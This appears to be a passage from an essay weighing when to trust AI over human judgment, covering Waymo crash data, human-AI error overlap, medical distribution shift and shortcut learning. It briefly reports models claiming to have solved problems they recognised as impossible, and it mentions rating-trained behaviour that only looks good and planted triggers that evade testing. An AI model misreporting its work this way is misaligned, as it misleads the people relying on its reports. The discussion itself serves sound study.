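Rare, severe errors are a reason to override an AI only if the alternative does better on them. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison also make such errors, and unlike driverless cars, they can be drunk or tired. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%, though these factors don't always cause the crash.

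Much of the human risk of serious crashes therefore comes from particular drivers on particular nights. A sober, attentive person is safer than the average that Waymo uses, and could reasonably object to the comparison. But a driver with half the average rate would still have had about 29 serious crashes over the distance in which Waymo cars had three. Because three is a small count, Waymo's true rate could be high enough to produce about nine crashes over that distance, which is still less than a third of that driver's total. On the streets Waymo has measured, a person who insists on driving because the software might do something terrible is probably choosing the greater risk of a serious crash.

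The same mistake in public policy can lead to more deaths. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Kalra and her colleague David Groves compare two scenarios from a model. In the first, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all of them.

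This model measures outcomes in deaths, so it already gives weight to the worst errors. Its result depends heavily on the assumptions that the first cars are safer than people and that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. The first assumption is hard to check. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, confirming a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, so no regulator could have verified in 2020, from driving records alone, that the cars had reached the safety level required for release in the model. Kalra also warned that one bad crash could cause a backlash that stopped the industry, and thought the right time to release the cars was somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

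Crash data can help assess the fear of disasters that nobody has seen. Waymo's cars had 55 fewer serious crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that a kind of failure that never occurred over that distance would occur, on average, at most about three times in the next 271 million miles. At that rate, each occurrence would have to cause more than 18 serious crashes to cancel the benefit. The record is therefore enough to dismiss the fear of an unseen failure that affects one car at a time, as long as the cars keep driving on the same kinds of road. It can't rule out a software fault that affects hundreds of cars at once, and a single human driver's mistake almost never does that much damage.

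## AI mistakes that people would not make

When Waymo's driverless cars drove into closed freeway lanes, any passenger who knew how to drive could have seen that something was wrong. The case for sanity checks, in which a person quickly looks for gross errors without redoing the task, is based on errors like this. If an AI sometimes makes mistakes that are obvious to people, a person who is worse than the AI overall can still catch them.

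Suppose 300 of the AI's 1,000 errors in the running example are obvious to the human. If she corrects them, her final answers will be more accurate than the AI's as long as she wrongly rejects fewer than 300 of its 99,000 correct answers. She can do this without any skill at the cases where the AI's judgment is better than hers.

### Scattered and confident errors

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that AI errors differ from human ones more in how weird they are than in how frequent or severe they are. People tend to err at the edge of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often answer "I don't know" to calculus questions. People also err more when they are tired or distracted. Institutions have learned to plan around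 these patterns. Casinos, for instance, rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes if they do the same task for too long.

According to Schneier and Sanders, large language models' errors are spread more evenly across subjects than people's are, and the models state them as confidently as truths. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. If this is right, the user of an AI has to glance at every answer, even to easy questions, whereas the client of a human accountant can concentrate on the difficult items. However, absurd errors like the one about cabbages are easy to spot.

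The essay gives examples rather than counts, and it also lists ways in which language models err like people. Rewording a question changes a model's answers, as it changes people's answers to opinion polls, and models sometimes lose track in the middle of a long document. Later measurements also weaken the claim about confidence, because they show that models tend to be somewhat less confident when they are wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet had a 73% chance of stating higher confidence on a question it got right than on one it got wrong. Gemini had a 68% chance, and random confidence ratings would give 50%.

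### Measuring error overlap

To find out whether an AI errs where people do, researchers give both the same cases and mark each answer right or wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, define the observed error overlap, c_obs, as the share of cases on which the two judges are both right or both wrong. Two accurate judges will agree on most cases by luck alone. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is

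c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, measures how far the observed overlap exceeds the expected one, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it by:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The formula is Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard measure of agreement between raters, applied to whether the judges are right rather than to the answers they give. Two judges' errors on the same case count as overlapping even if their wrong answers differ. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fall on exactly the same cases.

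Suppose two judges, each 90% accurate, assess the same 1,000 cases. If each case has two possible answers and the judges' errors are independent, they should agree on about 820 cases, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Errors | Both right | One right | Both wrong | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | 180 | 10 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Partly shared | 855 | 90 | 55 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
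| Identical | 900 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The second judge is right on 90 of the 100 cases that the first gets wrong if their errors are independent, and on none of them if their errors are identical. In the middle row, the second judge in effect copies the first on half the cases and answers independently on the rest. Klein and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ equals this copying rate whenever the two judges are equally accurate.

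κ can mislead when one judge is much better than the other. Suppose that all 1,000 of the AI's errors in the running example were also among the human's 5,000 errors. She could not correct any of them, yet κ would be only about 0.32, because she also makes 4,000 errors that the AI avoids. If the AI made only 100 errors, again all shared, κ would be about 0.04. A low κ between a person and a more accurate AI is therefore weak evidence that the person can help. The catch rate is more relevant for a sanity check.

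### From image models to language models

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard image-recognition networks trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, κ, which measures how much two observers' errors overlap beyond chance, averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. The networks' errors overlapped far more with one another than with people's. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs did not make more humanlike errors on the mixed pictures or on line drawings, but they did on silhouettes.

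People were more accurate than the networks on the altered pictures, which could explain part of the gap. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later set of comparisons by the same method, with 52 models and 17 kinds of altered image, and calculated margins of error. The gap between people and machines remained, but many reported differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise.

Newer image models make mistakes somewhat more like people's. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that, on the same 17 kinds of image, the average κ was 0.43 between people and 0.28 between people and OpenCLIP, a strong model. Blurring the images first raised the model's κ to 0.37, probably because people miss fine detail in a brief glimpse. But it also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. Wolff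 and colleagues think this trade-off is fundamental, since a machine that is more accurate than people must use features that people don't.

Schneier and Sanders suggest engineering language models so that their mistakes are more like those people make. Such mistakes would be easier to anticipate, but the blurring result suggests that this change may reduce accuracy. A human checker would also be more likely to make the same ones.

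People have lost much of their advantage on strange pictures. In the 2020 study, people classified 75% of silhouettes correctly, while the networks averaged 54%. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions that were unlikely to appear in any model's training data, such as rebuilding a photograph with small pictures as tiles. The best models matched or beat the best of the 19 people tested.

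The evidence on language models is mixed, but much of it shows that their errors overlap substantially with people's. For Sonnet and the human committees in the study by Shi and colleagues, κ works out at 0.39, close to the figure for two people looking at distorted images, although the tasks were very different. Sonnet and the committees were about equally accurate, so it is fair to compare their errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that on everyday reasoning questions, answers from Gemma, a small Google model, often correlated with people's answers as closely as people's answers correlated with one another. Language models may pick up human errors because they learn from human writing.

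In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science questions. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

One result points the other way. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two specially trained language models, working together, with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. The models were right on 56 pitches and the experts on 37. The experts were right on 13 of the 33 pitches that the models got wrong, about the same rate as on all pitches, and the two groups were right on the same pitches about as often as chance would predict (κ = 0.03). The experts could therefore have corrected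 some of the models' mistakes, but their answers did not show which pitches to trust them on.

### Humanity's First Exam

AI could overlap with people on hard questions and still fail on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants.

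In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a family of questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 12 models in the paper's main comparison scored 18.6%. All five top models could solve every family when allowed several tries, so their errors were mostly lapses rather than gaps in ability.

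A single score can hide the same inconsistency on harder work. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol did not have clearly different scores on their first run through a set of 25 problems. But Astra solved all 25 on every run, while Sol solved only 16 on all three of its runs. Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers, which people would find too annoying. If the errors are lapses, this could catch many of them without a human checker.

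Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%) among the main types. This concentration is some evidence that AI errors are not spread evenly over subjects, but 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image, so the choice of questions explains part of it. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

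To build the exam, the researchers began with widely shared social-media posts about AI blunders, then wrote new questions of similar kinds. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers thought that a failure would look absurd. The exam therefore shows that absurd failures exist, but not what share of an AI's errors are absurd. It probably overstates how often the top models fail on easy questions in general, since it leaves out those that all five models always answered correctly. It may also miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test.

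On SimpleBench, another test of this sort, people no longer lead. The test has more than 200 questions on everyday reasoning, many of them trick questions, and nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Its makers used to report that this average beat every model they had tested, including Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed out that claim.

### Strange errors and noticeable errors

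The argument for sanity checks conflates strange errors with noticeable ones. An error is strange if people would seldom make it on the same case, and noticeable if someone who looks at the answer can quickly see that it is wrong. Error consistency measures only strangeness.

Some AI mistakes that people would not make are easy to spot. Chatbots have told people to add glue to pizza, and a reader needs no cooking skill to reject that advice, because almost everyone knows not to eat glue. The same would be true if an AI prescribed 4,000 pills a day, since almost everyone knows that is too many.

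In the mug question, by contrast, an AI's wrong answer of five looks plausible. The correct answer is four, and few people who counted carefully would say five, but a checker has to look at the picture and count the mugs to find the error, which means redoing the task. That takes a few seconds for one picture, but a company that uses AI to process 100,000 pictures would have to pay people to do the work it bought the AI to do. A sanity check can therefore fail even on questions that people can easily answer.

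The software that missed collapsed lungs in untreated patients made a more dangerous error of this kind. It had probably learned to look for the chest drains of treated patients, whereas a radiologist would not take the absence of a drain as a sign of health. The strangeness of the mistake would not show in the software's report, because a false report of no collapsed lung looks the same as a true one.

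Language models can also make strange errors that look like success. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* reports that models sometimes recognise that a problem has no solution but still claim to have solved it. A human engineer who noticed this would usually mention it, so a manager used to supervising people may believe the claim.

### Whether errors become harder to notice

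There are reasons to expect glaring errors to disappear first. People report and share them, and developers can then train the next model to avoid them. Many developers also train language models on human ratings, and raters can only penalise the errors they notice. Shi and colleagues warn that such ratings can reward behaviour that looks good but isn't. Such training would reduce glaring errors more than plausible ones.

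The direct evidence is limited but points the same way. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit several clues, and researchers sorted the wrong answers by hand. A weak model, Fietje, was clearly not up to the task. The wrong answers of two strong OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, usually fitted one or two of the clues, as did those of the best human solver. Someone who checked only the first clue might well accept such an answer.

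*CulturalRiddles* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models graded answers to riddles from many cultures. Overall, the AI graders agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another. But they were lenient on the strongest models, together accepting 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Because the graders were AI models, the result shows only that an otherwise reliable judge can miss strong models' errors.

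People's ability to detect a model's errors may also depend on more than its accuracy. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes error verifiability as a separate measure of a language model's quality. In its small study, 19 people judging answers to a set of 40 questions were right a little over 80% of the time.

An AI whose errors are harder to notice is not necessarily more dangerous to follow. Suppose an improved version of the AI in the running example makes 500 errors, 50 of them glaring. A sanity check that catches every glaring error now removes 10% of the errors instead of 30%, but 450 errors remain, compared with 700 before the improvement. Unless these errors are much more harmful than the earlier ones, the user is better off.

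An AI that is better than people overall can still make glaring errors. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes even though they had far fewer crashes than human drivers, and Go programs that beat every human player have had weaknesses that amateurs could exploit. A sanity check may be most useful for such an AI, whose rare mistakes can be obvious and harmful.

But an answer that looks odd may still be right. In the Dutch puzzles, the researchers found that Luna and Sol each gave three answers that differed from the official solution but were equally correct. As an AI improves, it makes fewer gross errors and may find more correct answers that people did not expect, so a person's surprise becomes weaker evidence that the AI is wrong.

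## Cases unlike those the AI was tested on

The track-record argument assumes that the case in front of you is like the cases the AI was tested on. That can stop being true even if the AI doesn't change. Suppose that in the running example the rare kind of case grows from 1% to 10% of the total, perhaps because a hospital starts admitting patients it used to send elsewhere, while the AI's error rate on each kind stays the same.

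| Kind of case | Cases | AI errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90,000 | 364 | 4,455 |
| Rare | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 6,364 | 5,455 |

The human is now the better source, although neither judge has changed. This happens whenever the rare kind makes up more than one case in twelve. Someone who knows the error rate on each kind and the new share of each can work this out without another test, but the 99% figure alone is not enough.

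### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians sort distribution shifts by which part of the relation between inputs x and correct answers y has changed.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x) | Developers train a prostate-scan model mostly on younger men, and a clinic uses it on older men |
| Prior probability shift | P(y), how common each answer is | P(x given y) | A screening programme uses a model built on hospital patients, who are much more often ill |
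| Concept shift | P(y given x), the relation between input and answer | P(x) | A new virus causes fevers that used to point to a bacterial infection |

Most real shifts mix the three types, as Groh points out, but the types differ in how much a user can do about them. Covariate shift can be harmless. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that a model can apply a correctly learned relation to a new population if its training data covered the sorts of patients found there. The AI in the running example does worse because it never learned the rare kind properly.

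Prior probability shift, a change in how common a condition is, can make a model's flags much less reliable without lowering its average accuracy. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. If 20% of patients are sick, 82% of its flags are correct. If 2% are sick, only 27% of its flags are correct, but its overall accuracy rises from 94% to 94.9% because it is more accurate on healthy patients, who now make up a larger share. A hospital that knows how common the disease is locally can correct for this.

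Concept shift is the hardest to repair, because a model trained on the old data learns a relation that no longer holds. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution unless someone knows how the relation has changed. In a well-known medical case, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program comes from Epic Systems, whose software holds many American hospitals' patient records. One of the researchers who wrote *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) chaired the committee that made the decision, in April 2020. The paper attributes the problem to the pandemic, which changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

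The alert counts fit this explanation but don't prove it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. But the study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

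### Features that predict the answer only in the training data

Some models fail in new places because they never learned the task their developers intended. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the term shortcut learning for reliance on features that predict the answer in the training data but have no causal connection to it, such as the marks a particular scanner leaves on an image. A shortcut also works on held-back test cases from the same source, so using it raises a model's score on an ordinary test.

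During the first year of the pandemic, several teams reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models from similar data. The 408 images of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 images of other patients came from a single American hospital. The models could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to identify infected patients. They did very well on held-back images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

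DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features responsible. Maps of the pixels that most affected the output often highlighted the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, which had a different style in each source. To test the effect of these markers, the researchers swapped them between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by about 280 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the infected patients' X-rays, also raised the odds.

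Drawing all the images from one region did not solve the problem. Models the team trained only on the Spanish data did well on held-back Spanish images and badly elsewhere. Passing a test at another hospital does not prove that a model has learned to detect the disease, either. The researchers showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals too. If infected patients differ from others in these respects everywhere, a model can use the difference as a shortcut and still pass. These models probably did little harm to patients, since DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent".

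### A sepsis model at hundreds of hospitals

Epic's sepsis model, by contrast, was in use at hundreds of hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis patients (67%). It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and about one in eight alerts was correct. Of the 843 sepsis patients it caught, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics.

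The developer had reported much better results. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan (*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*) that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. So part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis rather than a change in the patients. Another possible cause is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model may have gained accuracy from patients whom doctors were already treating, much as the collapsed-lung software did from chest drains.

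The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), its AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan (*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*) reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A cancer centre could therefore have learned very little from one average over all these hospitals.

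In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, with the old version running silently on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the results were in line with the developer's, 0.83 to 0.86.

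Yet the same score meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of alerts were right across the sites. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or burden its nurses with false alarms. Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

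A model can also go out of date in the hospital that built it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed about one more case and raised about seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010.

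### Newer evidence on X-rays and tissue images

The X-ray problem persists in models trained on a single source. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models*, trained two widely used networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from a Stanford collection and tested them on images from another hospital system. Their AUCs fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. For collapsed lungs, DenseNet had a higher AUC than ResNet on the Stanford images (0.935 to 0.914) but a lower one on the other system's images (0.810 to 0.836), so a hospital in the second system that relied on the Stanford scores would have chosen the worse model for its own patients.

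The home test had only 202 images, too few to be sure which network performed better, and the drop is clearer for fluid around the lungs than for collapsed lungs. The researchers found a plausible cause of the drop. In 15 of the 18 cases where DenseNet correctly and confidently reported a collapsed lung, and in all eight of its confident false alarms, its output depended mainly on the upper right of the chest, where the condition was probably overrepresented in the Stanford data.

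Both networks are designs from the 2010s. Developers now often start from foundation models, which are much larger and trained on varied images. These models can still contain information about where an image came from. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of such models, describes an experiment on UNI, a foundation model for images of tissue samples. A classifier could identify the hospital from UNI's internal representation of an image with an AUC of 0.948. Filtering out most of this information lowered that figure to 0.579, but lowered the AUC for detecting disease only from 0.982 to 0.961.

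UNI's representation therefore contained information identifying the hospital, but disease detection hardly depended on it. The review distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it, and recommends testing for reliance by changing the suspected cue while leaving the medical content unchanged, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. Larger models don't necessarily avoid shortcuts, but evidence that a model could use one doesn't show that it does.

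### Whether the AI can raise the alarm itself

Users would not need to recognise unfamiliar cases if the AI detected them. One possible signal is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Confidence is well calibrated if, for instance, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Developers establish calibration on familiar cases, and it may not hold on others. On images from the second hospital system, Zhang and colleagues' models averaged 70% to 83% confidence in their wrong answers.

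The researchers also tried a standard correction, temperature scaling. The models convert a raw score z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and temperature scaling replaces z with z/T, where T is fitted on test cases. The models had been underconfident on the Stanford images, so the fitted T was between 0.75 and 0.82, which pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1. At T = 0.75, 80% confidence becomes about 86%. In the new hospital system, the correction left the average calibration error almost unchanged but raised confidence in wrong answers in all four combinations of model and disease. For a given disease, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a doctor pick out the doubtful ones.

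Out-of-distribution detectors are programs that try to identify unfamiliar inputs. Many measure how far the model's representation of a new input lies from its representations of the training inputs, or whether its prediction is unusually uncertain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such methods have errors that no tuning can remove, because an unfamiliar input need not produce an odd representation or an uncertain prediction. A model learns to represent the features that helped it in training, and these may not include the ones that distinguish the new input.

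Both signals are therefore weakest where a model relies on a shortcut. If the collapsed-lung software did rely on chest drains, it may represent an untreated patient's X-ray much like a healthy person's and confidently report no collapsed lung. The case is dangerous because the model ignores the feature that makes it unusual, and so does a detector that depends on the model's representation.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove a general version of this point in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. If two models are identical except that one gives heavy weight to a feature v, and v is zero in every test case, they give the same answers with the same confidence on the test. No measure of accuracy, calibration or confidence can then tell them apart. If v is 1 in some real cases, the extra weight flips the second model's answers. Finding the difference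 requires examining how the models compute their answers or seeing the new cases. The proof shows only that such pairs of models exist, but a rare spurious feature or a trigger planted by an attacker would behave in nearly this way.

Warnings can still work when they draw on the new cases. Shakhovska and colleagues built a monitor that compares incoming data with the original data, without needing to know the correct answers. On texts about climate change, its readings tracked the model's errors closely up to six years ahead. Letting the model decline doubtful cases cut its error rate by 28%, though someone still has to decide those cases. Monitoring a stream of inputs can also reveal gradual changes that can't be seen in any one case. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) found that a model's performance dropped considerably on images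 of lower quality and on patients with other illnesses. Hospitals may not routinely record image quality or these illnesses, so the paper recommends detecting such shifts from the images themselves.

### What past behaviour can rule out

All these warnings depend on knowing something about the new cases. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove what an observer can predict without such knowledge. The observer has seen everything an AI does in one setting and wants to predict its decisions in another. The AI chooses the decision with the highest expected payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to its internal model of cause and effect. That model is correct about the effects of every decision in the original setting, but the observer can't see it, and many models would fit the same behaviour. So the observer can rule out a decision only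 if some alternative is better under every model that fits.

A medical example shows how models that fit equally well can disagree. An AI chooses between treatments A and B. In its original setting, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of these patients, and A works for half of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients. A clinic wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure.

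Nobody has observed what happens when a drug changes the blood pressure of patients who would otherwise have had bad blood pressure. Under one model that fits all the data, treatment B would now work for 80% of patients and treatment A for 20%. Under another that fits equally well, B would work for 40% and A for 80%. The AI might recommend either treatment, and the clinic can't tell from the AI's record which one it will recommend.

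In this example the clinic at least knows what will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if we know only that some variables will behave differently, and not how, past behaviour doesn't let us rule out any decision. For any two decisions, some model that fits the past behaviour makes the first worse than the second by the largest amount the payoff scale allows. Castro and colleagues similarly point out that, without assumptions about how the new data differ, a model's accuracy on them can be arbitrarily poor.

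Users usually know something about the new setting. Bellot and colleagues show that if the observer knows which condition the new setting fixes, and that condition was common in the original data, the record can sometimes rule out a decision. Data from the new setting and observations of the AI in several settings also help, because each eliminates some of the models that fitted before. But partial knowledge may not be enough. In a variation on their example, an observer who knows that the share of patients with high blood pressure will rise from 40% to 90% still can't rule out either treatment.

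The proof applies to human decision-makers as well as machines. A doctor may rely on an internal picture of cause and effect, but if nothing is specified about how conditions have changed, her record is no better a guide to her performance than an AI's record is to its own. The theorem is a reason to distrust any record under those conditions, so it gives no reason to prefer the doctor's to the AI's.

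### How people do on unfamiliar cases

Whether to keep deferring to the AI on unfamiliar cases depends on how much each source's accuracy falls. In the running example, the AI errs in 1% of cases and the human in 5%, so the AI's error rate could rise almost fivefold while the human's stayed the same, and the AI would still be more accurate. If unfamiliar cases doubled both error rates, the AI's advantage would widen from 4 to 8 percentage points.

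Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, expect the AI's performance to drop more than people's on unfamiliar cases. They built a system that sends out-of-distribution cases to people, because they think human reasoning often adapts well to new situations. They cite a finding that people did better than algorithms at pricing quotes with unusual features. Groh adds that people can generally reason about combinations of circumstances they have never met. A doctor who has never seen a COVID-19 patient knows that a letter in the corner of an X-ray has nothing to do with the lungs. But Gao and colleagues' system first has to identify the unfamiliar cases, which it does with out-of-distribution detectors.

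The human advantage seems less certain against broadly trained models. The best image models at least matched people on LAION-C's artificial distortions, which were new to both. A case that is unfamiliar to one doctor may be familiar to a model trained on data from hundreds of hospitals, and the result about several settings gives a formal reason to expect such a model to be more predictable. This argument does not apply to narrow models like the COVID-19 detectors, and it is weak evidence about events that are new to everyone. Michigan's staff paused the sepsis alerts within four weeks of their first COVID-19 admission, but nobody measured whether they then recognised sepsis better than the model would have.

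Broad training also makes it harder to say which cases are unfamiliar. Lange's rule is not to defer to an AI outside its validated domain, but a general model's domain has no clear boundary.

A hospital can often measure how an AI performs on its own cases instead of assuming they resemble the test cases. Finlayson and colleagues suggest first running the model silently in the new setting, with its answers hidden from clinicians, before anyone relies on it. In the shifted version of the running example, a silent run of 1,000 cases would include about 100 of the rare kind. The AI would get about 60 of those wrong and the human about ten, which would be easy to see if someone sorted the cases by kind. The total errors, about 64 for the AI and 55 for the human, would be too close to show reliably which was more accurate.

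## Whether people can tell when an AI is outside its competence

Premise 3 of the track-record argument is that you have no reliable sign that the case in front of you is an exception. You could have such a sign if you knew which kinds of case the AI often gets wrong, or if you could see that a particular answer was wrong.

Knowing which kinds of cases an AI handles poorly is easier than spotting its individual wrong answers. Someone who has learned about these cases in advance, from a test report or a colleague, can send them to a human expert without judging any of the AI's answers. To spot a wrong answer, she needs a clue in the answer or enough skill to judge the case herself, and she needs this for each case. In experiments, people have learned which kinds of cases an AI handles poorly when they got quick feedback or a warning label, but they have mostly failed to spot individual wrong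 answers.

### Learning where an AI fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, tested whether people can learn when an AI errs under nearly ideal conditions. Participants in an online game watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI called Marvin advised them whether each one was defective. They could accept the advice or press a button that supplied the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so accepting paid off on average only if the advice was more than 80% likely to be right. Participants could not judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so they could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin erred.

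Marvin's errors followed a fixed pattern, such as being wrong about every small circle, and participants saw the result of each choice immediately. On average, their choices got closer to the best possible ones as they played. One participant learned to reject the advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. People did better when one pattern explained the errors than when there were two, and generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. Each version of the game had 25 players, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter, so the results overstate how well the average person does.

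Few jobs give people prompt feedback on their decisions. A lender who turns down an applicant never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) examined how people decide whether to rely on a model without such feedback. Participants predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, with advice from a model of unknown accuracy. The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about, and the model gave the same answer as most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. The more often it agreed, the more participants relied on it in the next ten cases. In a second experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases, and then based their reliance mostly on that figure.

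If an AI's errors are independent of yours, its agreement with your confident judgments is some evidence that it is accurate. If you and the AI tend to make the same errors, judging it by agreement will lead you to trust a model that shares your mistakes and distrust one that could correct them.

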